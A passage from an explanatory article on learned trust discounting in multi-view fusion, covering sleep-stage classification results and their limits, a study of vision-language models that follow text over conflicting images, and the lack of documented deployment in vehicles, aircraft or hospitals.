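| SleepEDF-78 | 78 | 85.3% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| MASS-SS3 | 62 | 88.9% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| SHHS | 329 | 88.2% | 87.4% | 87.9% |

The conflict-aware version beats averaging on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The best single-view network falls between the two on every dataset, slightly ahead of averaging and, on SHHS, only 0.3 points behind the conflict-aware version. The networks differ in more than their number of views, so these results don't isolate the value of the eye-movement signal, but they suggest that adding a second signal with simple fusion doesn't automatically improve results.

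In the one recording that Tian and colleagues analyse in detail, which has 774 segments of 30 seconds, a one-point gain in accuracy would also mean only about eight more correctly classified segments, or four minutes of sleep. They argue that 1% means dozens of correctly classified samples. N1, the light sleep between waking and deeper stages, remains the hardest stage to classify. Its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was between 44% and 61%, and on every dataset at least one competing method did better on it.

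The same recording suggests how selective prediction might work here. Conflict between the views was high (above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) in 149 of the 774 segments. About 43% of these fell at a transition between sleep stages, compared with 7% of the low-conflict segments. An expert who checked only the high-conflict segments would review 75 minutes of a recording of almost six and a half hours, and would see a little over half of the transitions. This would be a real saving of time if the classifier's errors are concentrated in those segments. That is still a guess, because the published counts relate conflict to transitions rather than errors, and they come from one person's night.

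The people in the study were also healthier than typical patients. SleepEDF-20 and MASS-SS3 consist of healthy sleepers, and Tian and colleagues selected 329 people from SHHS whose breathing was rarely interrupted during sleep, to reduce the influence of disease. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but sleep clinics mostly see people whose sleep is disturbed, and their signals may conflict for reasons that don't arise in healthy sleepers.

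Tian and colleagues expect their method to be clinically useful, but they tested it on stored recordings, not in a clinical trial. A trial would have to show that clinicians who use the fused output reach better diagnoses, or reach them faster without more errors. They also didn't test learned trust, because their rule has no trust network. EDP-MVC does learn discounts, but its test on Alzheimer's patients also used stored data.

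### Language models that receive conflicting images and text

Chatbots that accept pictures can also receive conflicting views, such as a photograph of one medicine and a typed description of another. They usually have no separate opinion for each input and no explicit fusion rule, so trust discounting can't be applied to them directly. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models with text that matched, contradicted or was unrelated to the image. When the two conflicted, the models tended to follow the text, even on questions that the image alone could answer. Larger language models were only slightly less prone to this. Further training on examples with varied text reduced the problem.

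The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may well have changed. The failure is still instructive because it resembles a fixed weight in favour of one view. A user's wrong description could make the model answer incorrectly even when the photograph is clear, and the reply might not mention that the two conflict.

### Is anyone using learned trust discounting?

The published support for TF, ECML and TMUR comes from experiments on stored datasets, none of which documents the methods' use in a vehicle, an aircraft or a hospital. Waymo's statement that it combines cameras, lidar and radar doesn't document such use either, because it doesn't specify how the system weights them. The statement would be true of a system that used fixed weights, a network that learns from all the sensors together, or something like a trust network.

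The aviation cases show that a developer would need to document more than the choice of rule. For the 737 MAX, regulators could specify a disagreement of 5.5 degrees and state what happens above it. A learned trust value has no such natural unit. Before anyone could set a similar limit on it, the developer would have to show that the trust values are accurate, including when the views conflict. Lu and colleagues haven't tested that, even on their benchmarks.
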